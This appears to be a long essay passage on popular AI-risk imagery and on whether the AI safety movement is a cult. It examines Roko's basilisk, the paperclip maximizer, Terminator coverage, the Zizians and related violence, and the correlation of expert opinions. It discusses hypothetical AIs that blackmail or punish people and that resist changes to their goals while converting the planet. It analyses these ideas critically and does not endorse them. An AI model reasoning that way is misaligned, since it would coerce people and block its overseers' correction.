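Jokes about AI risk often use the same three images: an AI that tortures people who failed to help build it, an AI that turns the planet into paperclips, and the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. The torturing AI comes from a 2010 blog post whose author wanted nobody to build one. The paperclips come from a 2003 paper whose author thought people should build superintelligence as soon as they could do so carefully. Neither writer presented the image as a forecast, but critics have often treated both as what people in the field expect.

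### What Roko argued

According to Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong user called Roko posted a thought experiment on July 23, 2010, under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". It was later named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because the argument implied that just hearing it put a person in danger.

The argument starts from Yudkowsky's suggestion that a superintelligent AI should pursue what humanity would want on fuller reflection, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Such an AI could do enormous good, and more of it the sooner it existed, so it would have a reason to want people in the past to fund the work that led to it. Roko raised the "ominous possibility" that it would punish anyone who had known about existential risks and had given less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing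 them. People who expected the punishment would donate. People who had never thought about such an AI could not respond to its threats, so it would mainly target those who had, including anyone who read Roko's post.

According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko concluded that nobody should build a powerful AI with this goal. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute, Roko replied that he sided with the mob. Many retellings reverse his conclusion and present the basilisk as a reason to help build the AI, or as a way to raise money for it.

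Retellings also tend to say that the AI will copy a dead person's mind and torture the copy. This should frighten only someone who believes a perfect copy of them would be them. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) mocks the idea by asking whether readers would be terrified to learn that somebody might torture a simulated character based on them.

### How a future threat could work

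The strangest part of the argument is that a punishment in the future could influence a donation in 2010. Roko drew on debates about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Alignment Forum uses, you would win these amounts:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $10 | $0 |
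| You defect | $15 | $1 |

If the other player cooperates with probability p whatever you do, cooperating earns you 10p dollars on average, and defecting earns you 15p + (1 − p), or 14p + 1. Defecting earns 4p + 1 dollars more, which is positive for every p. In causal decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, only the effects of a choice matter, so defecting is the rational choice.

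But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice. The only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, so cooperating is better, even though your choice doesn't cause your copy's. Yudkowsky devised timeless decision theory to handle cases like this, where two decisions match because the same reasoning produced both.

The two players do not have to live at the same time. If a person in 2010 could predict a future AI's reasoning exactly, they would expect punishment only if the AI really was going to punish. An AI using timeless decision theory might then carry out the punishment, because only an AI that would do so could have made the person comply.

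### Why the AI would gain nothing

By the time the AI exists, people will have either donated or not. Torturing those who did not would use resources and could not change the past. An AI that followed causal decision theory would not do it, and anyone who understood how the AI reasoned would know that.

The threat in Roko's basilisk fails even under timeless decision theory. Let G be what the AI gains from a donation and C what it loses by punishing someone who refuses. Let a be the probability that a person donates if the AI really would punish, and b the probability that they donate if it would not. A policy of punishing is worthwhile only if (a − b)G is greater than (1 − a)C. For a to differ from b, people must be able to tell an AI that will punish from one that won't, long before either exists, and nobody can. A reader in 2010 would be equally frightened in both cases, so a equals b,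 the AI gains nothing from the policy, and it should not punish anyone.

Yudkowsky made much the same point on Reddit in 2014. A blackmailing AI would prefer that people believe its threat without its using resources to carry it out, and he thought nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be a suitable victim. People can also adopt a firm policy of ignoring blackmail, which removes the reason to try it. According to the Alignment Forum, no one has formally worked out which decision theories resist blackmail, but this open problem does not make Roko's AI any more threatening.

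Another difficulty is that one can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people for having helped, perhaps because they rushed its construction or supported a competitor. If this AI and the basilisk are equally likely and equally cruel, helping and refusing carry the same expected punishment, so the threat gives no reason to do either. Pascal's wager has the same weakness, since a different god might punish the beliefs that the first one rewards. Arguing that an AI is more likely to favor its builders than to punish them requires knowing a good deal about the motives of a mind that doesn't exist yet. An AI also has little to gain by threatening people who can't tell what it wants.

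### How the ban spread the story

Yudkowsky replied within days, partly in capital letters. He called Roko an idiot and said that superintelligent blackmailers could have a motive to carry out their threats only if people thought about them in enough detail. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years.

Yudkowsky later said that he had never believed Roko was right. He had feared that some variant of the idea might work, and he saw no reason to leave the post up because he thought nobody could benefit from reading it. His original comment partly supports this, since it doubted that anyone knew enough for the blackmail to succeed. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". A stranger who read that in 2010 could reasonably have concluded that he took the danger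 seriously.

A few months later, an anonymous editor added the episode to an article about LessWrong on RationalWiki, a site that criticizes pseudoscience, and assured readers, "Yes they really do believe that." LessWrong's users could not discuss the episode there, so RationalWiki remained the main source for years. RationalWiki's editors struggled to follow Roko's reasoning and took it for an advertisement for Yudkowsky's project. A copy of RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* records that Yudkowsky later gave the scenario a probability of about zero and called removing the post "a huge mistake".

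By June 2014 the story had reached the discussion site MetaFilter, where *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014) said that some people had suffered serious psychological distress. *Slate* followed in July with an article headlined "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and the webcomic *xkcd* also mentioned the basilisk that year. The number of victims seems to have grown as the story spread. Roko wrote in 2010 that one person at Yudkowsky's institute had nightmares, while *Slate*, citing Yudkowsky, reported that several LessWrong users had come close to breakdown.

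Television and celebrity gossip then took the basilisk to people who had never heard of LessWrong. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* reported that an interest in it had sparked the romance between Musk and Grimes, a musician. In the article's version of the thought experiment, people who help the AI guarantee their own obsolescence, and people who don't may suffer for eternity. This version leaves out Roko's donors and his argument against building the AI. Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* (2020) called the basilisk "basically a meme used to mock LW [LessWrong]", though the writer was unsure how seriously anyone had taken it.

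### Who believed it?

A few people believed the basilisk was real. One was the leader of the Zizians, a breakaway rationalist group, according to Wikipedia. The best evidence about everyone else comes from a 2016 survey of people in and around the LessWrong community. Of the 1,469 who gave an opinion, 1,055 (72%) said Roko's argument was wrong and 75 (5%) said it was correct. Another 339 thought it was correct but that, for other reasons, its conclusions did not apply. Eight of the 75 had also said they did not know what the basilisk was, so careless answers or jokes probably account for part of the 5%.

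About a fifth of respondents had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, if only for a moment, and 13 people said they had worried about it for a month or longer. The survey came six years after the post, and respondents chose whether to take part, so it may have missed people who had been frightened enough to leave. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole community lived in fear. The survey also provides no evidence that the basilisk raised much money, since believers accounted for about 5% of respondents' reported donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, roughly their share of the respondents.

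The same survey asked whether thought experiments like the basilisk are dangerous. Most people said no. Among those who said yes, the most common reason was that such thought experiments make everybody involved look foolish.

That worry was reasonable. In a passage that West Coast Stat Views reprinted in July 2026, Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs used the basilisk to attack *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky coauthored. Brown acknowledged that some doomers reject every version of the basilisk, but he still considered it typical of the powers they attribute to superintelligence. He said that the story "sticks in people's heads and colors their ideas about AI thereafter". But the usual argument for AI risk requires only a capable system with the wrong goal, not timeless decision theory or resurrected minds, so a person could accept every step of it and still find Roko's post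 absurd.

Advocates discuss the harm Brown describes in terms of "weirdness points". Peter Hurford, a writer in the effective altruism movement, argued that people have a limited number of these, so defending several strange ideas at once makes listeners dismiss all of them. The blogger Ozy Frantz thought looking strange could attract an audience open to new ideas. The basilisk may well have had both effects, since it brought LessWrong a great deal of attention, but nobody seems to have measured whether it attracted more people than it put off.

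### Paperclips

The paperclip maximizer has a more respectable origin than Roko's basilisk. It comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a short paper that mentions paperclips twice and that Bostrom described as a "cartoonish sketch".

The paperclips first appear in Bostrom's list of ways a superintelligence might differ from people. He wrote that its motives need not resemble ours. Its highest goal could be to serve humanity, and it could have no desire to rebel. It could also have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. The resistance is a case of instrumental convergence, since a change of goal would mean fewer paperclips.

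Later in the paper Bostrom described how this might happen by accident. Well-meaning programmers make a serious mistake in the goal system, and the AI turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. He gave no date or probability. The next sentence describes a subtler failure, in which an AI creates a world that people would now think desirable but that lacks something essential to a good life. Despite these dangers, he recommended building a superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, which seemed to him to minimize the overall risk. He thought it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

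*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) later named the idea behind the example the orthogonality thesis. It holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Paperclips illustrate this well because they are trivial. If the example had been an AI that wanted to conquer the world, readers might have thought the danger came from ambition or malice.

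A machine clever enough to take over the planet might well understand that humans think paperclips are pointless, but it would have no reason to stop making them unless it already cared about something besides paperclips. People often object that such a machine would see the pointlessness for itself. Bostrom even expected a superintelligence to surpass people at moral reasoning, but knowing what people value is different from wanting it. Philosophers who believe that moral truths motivate any fully rational mind can reject this answer, and they have a serious disagreement with Bostrom about ethics.

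Another objection concerns how engineers build AI. Bostrom's argument about resistance to change applied to a system with a clearly identified top goal, and he recommended building superintelligence that way. Today's large language models acquire their behavior from huge amounts of text and from feedback, and nobody writes a top goal into them, so the paperclip maximizer is a poor picture of current AI. Training could still produce goals nobody intended, but showing that it does requires evidence about training, which a thought experiment can't supply.

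Retellings have made the story sillier. *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, an article reposted by Innovation Toronto under the heading "Frankenstein's paperclips", describes an AI that "decides" to amass paperclips, whereas in Bostrom's version the programmers give it that goal by mistake. The article does explain that the "apparently silly scenario" has a serious point. In 2017 the idea became a computer game, *Universal Paperclips*. Critics who take the example as a prediction can dismiss it by pointing out that no company wants infinitely many paperclips. Nanotechnology already had a similar emblem in "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying machines that consumes the world.

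The paperclip maximizer has probably helped the argument for AI risk more than Roko's basilisk has, because anyone who asks what it means is told a real premise of that argument. People who hear only the joke come away thinking that some philosophers are afraid of paperclips. No study appears to have tested the example's effect, but an experiment could give some readers the argument with paperclips and others the argument with a less comical example, then compare how well they understand it and whether they take it seriously.

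### The Terminator

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, a military AI called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity and sends robots to hunt down the survivors. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) observes that serious writers on AI risk tend to emphasize machines that are indifferent to humans, whereas Skynet is hostile. Someone who thinks the danger depends on machines hating people can dismiss it by pointing out that computers don't feel hatred.

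Journalists still illustrate stories about AI with science fiction films. Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor* recounts that when diplomats met at the United Nations in 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, the *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" with a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*. Weapons that select targets without a human decision are a different problem from an AI that escapes human control, but news outlets use the Terminator to illustrate both. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report by the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, calls the Terminator "the image of choice" for many British news outlets when they discuss AI safety. According to the report, this is because editors short of time and money reach for familiar, sensational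 pictures, and film studios prefer to finance what has sold before.

People who warn about AI have used films too. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two physicists published a warning in the *Independent*, and its headline began with *Transcendence*, a new film about a superintelligent machine. The film made their warning timely and also linked it to science fiction.

The Royal Society feared that people would take exaggerated stories like The Terminator too seriously, which would misdirect public debate and research funding and lead to bad regulation, including rules that stifle innovation. Ridicule would instead discourage regulation, by making real warnings sound like a film plot. The Society's report summarizes discussions at four workshops with more than 150 experts and did not measure effects on the public, so we can't use it to judge which effect is stronger or whether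 either is large. Some participants thought fear had partly helped nuclear power by encouraging engineers to build safety into their work.

Films about AI have reached a large audience, but how much they shape the public's idea of AI is less clear. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 156 mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned any work of fiction and only two named *The Terminator*. People can still absorb a film's plot without citing the film. When the researchers showed respondents the idea that computers might become more powerful than people, 44% said they had come across it in the media or in conversation,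 and 30% thought it likely to come true.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, directly tested whether pictures affect support for AI. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI, along with a sentence about its benefits, a sentence saying it "could spell the end of humanity", both or neither. Each participant also saw one of three sets of pictures (virtual assistants, friendly robots, or Skynet's logo with a Terminator and the Marvel villain Ultron) or no pictures. Participants then rated their support for developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined these ratings into a scale from 0 to 4.

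The pictures alone made no significant difference, but they had a small effect in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the sentence about the end of humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the virtual assistants with the sentence about benefits. One glance at a picture is a weak test of the influence of a franchise that people have known for decades, but the result does not suggest that a Terminator photograph changes many minds by itself.

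Frightening labels also seem to matter less than one might expect. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found that support for banning autonomous weapons stayed the same whether her survey mentioned a campaign to stop "killer robots" or one against "fully autonomous weapons", though the phrase "killer robots" did seem to affect news coverage. She concluded that people feared the weapons themselves and that campaigners were channeling that fear rather than creating it.

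Longer texts can change opinions. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 Americans several pages to read and compared their views before and afterwards. Describing AI in humanlike terms made little or no difference. But the 97 people who read published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI changed their views substantially and began to describe AI in more humanlike language.

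All three experiments measured people's opinions of the technology or of banning it, not of the people issuing the warnings, so we still do not know whether a picture of the Terminator above an article makes the scientist quoted in it seem less credible.

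## Is the AI safety movement a cult, and would it matter?

Calling AI safety a cult attacks the people who warn about AI. Someone who accepts the accusation may stop listening to them without considering whether AI is dangerous. The accusation comes from an investor who wants companies to build AI faster and from critics who do not want general-purpose AI at all, and writers on every side cite real events to support it.

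### An apocalypse cult, or eugenics under another name

The investor Marc Andreessen said on a podcast in June 2023 that he had written a 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). The essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), says that "AI risk" has become a cult that has drawn in fringe characters, wealthy donors and some real experts. Andreessen writes that California has thousands of cults and that most do no harm, but that cults have trouble staying clear of violence.

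To show that the label fits, Andreessen inserts AI in square brackets into Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism. Millenarians expect a fundamental transformation of society, which he says is the arrival of AI. They think the world can only be changed by dramatic events, which he says are bans and airstrikes on data centers. They also expect the faithful to be rewarded in a purified world, which he glosses as "AI bans". The last comparison fails because a world that had banned advanced AI would look much like the present one, and extinction would kill believers along with everyone else.

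The definition fits some people's hopes better than their fears. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the ending preferred in "AI 2027", in which friends with champagne count down to the launch of a superintelligence in late 2040. He compares this to waiting for a machine God to grant salvation. But Andreessen also promises a transformed world, with an infinitely compassionate AI tutor for every child and a golden age of the arts, and a hostile editor could make his words sound religious too by inserting terms in square brackets.

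The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay line by line, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objected that shouting about a cult does not answer whether it will. Jacobs was a little harsh, because Andreessen had also argued that AI has no motive to kill anyone, since it is not alive and did not evolve by fighting to survive. Andreessen had also asked what evidence would prove the doomers wrong. Readers can weigh both arguments without knowing anything about cults.

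The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more scholarly charge in 2024, in the journal *First Monday*. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they wanted to know how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost anything, became the industry's dominant goal. They argue that the values behind this goal descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, that eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice survive among the people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to escape accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop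 safety protocols.

Part of the genealogy is easy to confirm. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. It is less clear how much this history explains about people working on AI today. Globaia, which has published a guide to the paper's definitions, cautions that not everyone associated with these movements holds all their views, and that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to the movements.

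Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who writes for the magazine *Asterisk*, thinks the acronym TESCREAL does describe something real. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* points out that Gebru and Torres apply it to both Andreessen and Yudkowsky, who want opposite things. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread among the stars, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share some premises as followers of one creed, when many effective altruists worry about AI and care nothing for transhumanism. The pairing also makes it harder to combine the two charges, because a cult that included both Andreessen and Yudkowsky would have no agreed doctrine on whether to build AI.

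### The Secular Solstice

The best evidence that the community resembles a religion is the Secular Solstice, a holiday it celebrates publicly. The web developer Raymond Arnold first tried it out on 19 friends in a New York apartment in 2011. On December 6, 2025, nearly 500 people filled a music hall in Berkeley for it. Royster's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* describes a live band, a 28-person choir and chandeliers that dimmed as the songs and speeches grew more somber. At the darkest point, Arnold sat on the edge of the stage and said, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Then the lights came up, and the evening ended with a song about humans leaving Earth.

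The guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, and two AI safety nonprofits, Redwood Research and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Arnold helps run LessWrong and the community's conference center, Lighthaven, and has called himself a "village priest" in earnest.

But many harmless groups sing together in the dark, so how the community handled disagreement is more informative about whether it is a cult. Anna Tchetchetkine, who directs the choir and works in policy at Google, told Royster that she was "not as doomy" as Arnold. In *Follow-through on Bay Solstice*, the organizer explained that he had wanted people to face the possibility that AI would soon kill everyone, but had not urged them to believe it. He asked anyone who had felt alienated to fill in a form. A small minority said they had felt alienated or annoyed, and he decided that AI pessimism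 should not become the holiday's regular theme. After an earlier Solstice, a churchgoing Christian who worked at an AI safety office and lived in a rationalist group house published *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, which rejects the event's whole narrative. About five people had told the writer beforehand that they were particularly interested in a churchgoer's opinion.

### Leverage Research, CFAR and the Zizians

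Some groups that grew out of the rationalist community did much more harm. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan interviewed ten people who had been involved with them. Brennan's sources included former partners and the father of a child's best friend, so they spoke freely, but Brennan was not a detached outsider. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and some of the groups seem to have hurt nobody.

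Leverage Research was an independent organization that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Members charted their own mental processes and practiced "belief reporting", in which they resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. "Debugging" sessions could last six or ten hours. Researchers started using "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that they thought passed between people through tiny expressions. Over time, many came to take the occult literally, which made it harder to settle even practical matters such as whose turn it was to buy groceries. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought one another with rituals.

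Nobody at Leverage fits the description of an all-powerful guru. Brennan's interviewees insisted that there was no single wrongdoer, and that a trainer who broke people down might be having panic attacks herself. Leverage was also never mainly an AI safety organization; one of its teams launched a cryptocurrency. Members grew so tired of defending Leverage at rationalist parties that they went to fewer of them, which isolated them further.

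The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches workshops on clear thinking, is closer to the movement's core. Andreessen supported the word "cult" with links that include a first-hand post about CFAR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Brennan accepts that CFAR sometimes blurred the lines between designing courses, managing staff and giving therapy, but thinks it was never nearly as bad as Leverage. CFAR tests new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and drops techniques that don't seem to help. Duncan is more critical of the wider scene and writes about psychological workshops that former participants call coercive. An hour with volunteers who then go home is certainly safer than a ten-hour session among housemates, but people who went through something worse may fairly feel that the average experience is irrelevant.

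The Zizians give the cult charge its force. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) describes them as a cultlike group linked to six deaths. Their alleged leader, Ziz LaSota, began in the rationalist community. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) calls LaSota an "ultraradical" within it. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, adds that LaSota does not represent the community.

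The criminal cases are moving slowly:

- LaSota faces a federal gun prosecution in Maryland and, as of November 2026, plans to act as her own lawyer.
- Teresa Youngblut could receive the death penalty if a jury convicts her of shooting a U.S. Border Patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025. Her lawyer complained in July that after 18 months he had received only limited evidence, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence in border patrol agent homicide* (2026). A hearing on September 28 was the first in more than a year, as Keays (2026) reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*.
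- Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko in June 2026 with murdering her parents, as Keays (2026) reported in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*.
- Maximilian Snyder stands accused of killing Curtis Lind, the main witness in a case against several members.

None of these victims was building AI, so it is hard to see the deaths as an attempt to stop it. Brennan instead blames an obscure version of decision theory that the Zizians had defended for years, under which a person should always escalate when threatened. It is related to the policy of ignoring blackmail that makes Roko's basilisk harmless, but it fails because a reputation for fighting back deters only people who have heard of it, and a landlord or a police officer probably hasn't. Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner life is speculative, since it has no former members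 to interview. Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If so, the usual account of a leader controlling her followers would not explain his alleged crime.

As a remedy, Brennan suggests that rationalists talk more about "ethical injunctions", meaning acts, such as murder, that are off limits however good the argument for them looks.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

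In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race, and Abrams describes a manifesto that listed AI executives to kill.

Abrams connects him to the movement through its language rather than through any organization. She thinks apocalyptic talk makes people more willing to take extreme action, and compares it with the rhetoric of Islamic State, white supremacists and the Unabomber. Much of the talk she quotes comes from executives, including Altman himself, who told the Senate that if the technology goes wrong "it can go quite wrong". Earlier in the year Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a sober, fact-based discussion of the risks, which Abrams considers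 the right approach.

Her own figures suggest that belief in an approaching end rarely leads to violence. In a 2022 poll she cites, nearly 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times, and almost none of them have carried out attacks. A few attackers can still do terrible harm, so people who warn about AI risk have good reason to condemn violence clearly and often. But they can do that without saying less than they believe. Hiding a real risk would also be dangerous, and if they are wrong about the risk, the remedy is to show why.

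### Leaders, isolation, exits and dissent

Scholars of new religious movements mostly avoid the word "cult", because outsiders use it for any small religion they dislike. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki kept the word but reserved it for ideological organizations that are held together by charismatic ties and demand total commitment. In practice, this means asking how much authority a leader has, how cut off the members are, what they lose by leaving and what happens to people who disagree.

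Yudkowsky wrote the texts that drew people together, and several of Brennan's interviewees said those texts contain the raw material for a cult. In them, he promises an art of thinking that will make the reader brilliant, happy and important to humanity's future. But Brennan reports that he has stayed out of the community's institutions, spends time with people who disagree with him and rarely tells his readers to do anything. At the Solstice he told the audience that going insane because the world is ending is "a skill issue". The best evidence that he lacks a cult leader's power is that many people who learned about AI risk from him have taken jobs at the leading AI companies, even though he wants those companies to stop.

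Leverage researchers were isolated. They lived together, dated one another and relied on the organization for meals, transport and even handling their mail. Teams kept their work secret from each other, so the healthier teams could not check the others. The Zizians were more isolated still, and several people told Brennan that the main sign someone had joined was that they disappeared from the internet for months. The wider AI safety field publishes constantly and argues on social media, but some of its members work, live and socialize in the same circle, which Brennan warns against.

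How much someone would lose by leaving the AI safety movement varies a great deal. An engineer at Google DeepMind who stops believing in AI risk can keep working as an engineer. Someone who lives on small grants in an expensive city, and whose landlord, employer and partner all belong to the movement, could lose their home, income and relationship at once. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of troubled groups, told Brennan that people leave the same organization with very different experiences, and that a major reason is whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. Many of those who ended up in the worst groups were mentally ill, unemployed or estranged from their families.

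When someone complained, the leader of Black Lotus, a rationalist camp at the Burning Man festival, would ask four followers about the complaint, find the one who agreed with him and send that person to talk to whoever had complained. The wider community lets its critics publish. Brennan's two essays, the Christian's review and the choir director's doubts would be unlikely in a group that punished disagreement.

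By these measures Leverage qualifies in part, the Zizians probably do, and the AI safety movement as a whole does not. The movement's surroundings better fit what the sociologist Colin Campbell in 1972 called a "cultic milieu", a loose world of people drawn to ideas that established institutions reject. Small cults keep forming in such a milieu and dissolving back into it. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who knew both Zizians and people at Leverage, described a similar pattern to Brennan, in which rationalists distrust the usual experts and decide to think for themselves, but some do it badly and others "outsource their thinking" to a new authority.

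Research on actual new religions also suggests that strange beliefs and intense workshops do not necessarily amount to control. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, whose members were known as Moonies, and found that about nine in ten people who attended its residential workshops never joined. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), she concluded that brainwashing could not explain why the others did.

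Most of Brennan's interviewees thought their group's beliefs themselves did the damage, and Brennan disagrees with the many academics who treat such beliefs as rationalizations for what really controls people, such as threats and lack of sleep. Believing that humanity may soon die out makes nursing or writing novels feel pointless, and it makes a quarrel about the dishes feel like one about the fate of the world. People who could not get a job in AI safety were especially vulnerable, because joining a dubious project could look like their only way to help.

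Brennan's counterexample from the same community is Mike Blume, who was depressed, lonely and out of work when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the entire future depended on it, and his housemates helped him learn to program. He is now a programmer who donates to AI safety and to global health charities. Brennan found that groups tended to stay healthy when they worked on something outside themselves and could tell whether they had succeeded, and tended to go wrong when they spent their days analyzing one another.

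### Where an idea comes from

Even if everyone who warned about AI belonged to a cult, it would not follow that AI is safe. That inference would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who built much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but that does not make the correlation coefficient invalid.

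The TESCREAL paper is more careful than this, because Gebru and Torres mainly discuss values. Someone's intellectual ancestry may well help explain whose interests they forget, or why they would trade the welfare of living people for that of trillions who do not yet exist. It is much weaker evidence about whether engineers can control a system more capable than themselves. Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is factual. Whether someone worries more about AI or the climate depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years.

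The source of a claim can still affect how much to trust it when one cannot check it. Someone who believes in AI risk only because impressive people do should become less confident on learning that those people hold many unfounded beliefs. That person is then left to weigh the evidence or admit not knowing, but has no new reason to think the risk is not real.

### Counting opinions that are not independent

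A better argument, which doesn't depend on the cult label, is that a hundred worried experts may have made far fewer than a hundred separate judgments. The anthropologist Mollie Gleiberman says in *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) that rationalists and effective altruists built "a vast, well-funded ecosystem to spread, amplify and validate their ideology". Duncan says outright that they are not a secret society, but describes a social scene in which friendships, funding and romances are tied to the institutions that ask for the public's trust.

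A standard statistical formula shows how large the loss can be. Suppose everyone's estimate of a risk is off by a similar amount, the estimates aren't systematically too high or too low, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The average of n such estimates is then only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The correlations below are invented, since nobody has measured the real one.

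| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.3 between their opinions, the whole audience at the Solstice would provide little more evidence than three people who reached their views independently. Adding members hardly helps, because the effective number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, whereas one more person who reached a view separately adds almost a full opinion. Brennan likewise advises people to check an argument themselves before believing it because everyone seems to, or to ask somebody outside their friend group whom nobody in the group introduced to them.

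This matters most for the probabilities that reporters quote. The odds that Alexander and Hubinger gave, and Arnold's estimate above 50%, all come from people who read the same authors and move in overlapping circles. So does the 20% that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave in November 2026 for the chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. It would be a mistake to treat these as four independent estimates, and they are not even estimates of the same event. People also tend to join AI safety organizations because they already find the argument convincing, so agreement within them partly reflects who applied.

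The discount has limits, though. The formula concerns shared errors, but people can also agree because they have seen the same good evidence. Many astronomers are friends, for example, but they agree that Jupiter has moons because the moons have been observed. The discount also doesn't apply to an argument or experiment that a stranger can check, because its soundness doesn't depend on whether the author's friends like it. And it applies equally to skeptics, including technology investors, who also share friends and financial interests.

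### Concern outside the network

Turing and Good raised the concern decades before the rationalist network existed. Hinton and Bengio are harder to classify as independent. They owed nothing to rationalist donors, but they spoke out in 2023, years after Bostrom's and Russell's books came out, and their alarm is partly a response to other people's arguments. It still deserves considerable weight, because they had the expertise to reject those arguments and a professional interest in doing so.

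When an opponent of the AI safety movement agrees that AI is dangerous, that can count for more than a supporter's agreement. Torres calls the TESCREAL movements "profoundly dangerous" but also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate. Torres is not a complete outsider, though, having been a longtermist philosopher before turning against the movement. Gregory Conti, a conservative writer whom Wennerberg mentions, wants to shut AI down.

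Public concern about extinction is widespread but adds little independent evidence. Most Americans in the *Politico* poll saw at least a moderate risk of extinction. This suggests that Wennerberg was generalizing from an unusual audience when he concluded that very few people outside rationalist circles take the doomsayers seriously. He had asked at a book talk in November why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centers have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. But most of the worried Americans have presumably not studied the question, and learned of it from the news, films or campaigners.

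Groups worried about AI have also recruited some of the newer people warning about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley where recruits who normally make videos about romance novels, climate change and tech tips got advice on how to warn their viewers about rogue AI. The creators may be sincere and even right, but someone who hears the same warning from a dozen of their channels has not heard twelve independent opinions. Surveys of AI researchers, most of whom are outside the movement's social circles, are a better source of those.

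## Does ridicule change what people believe or dare to say?

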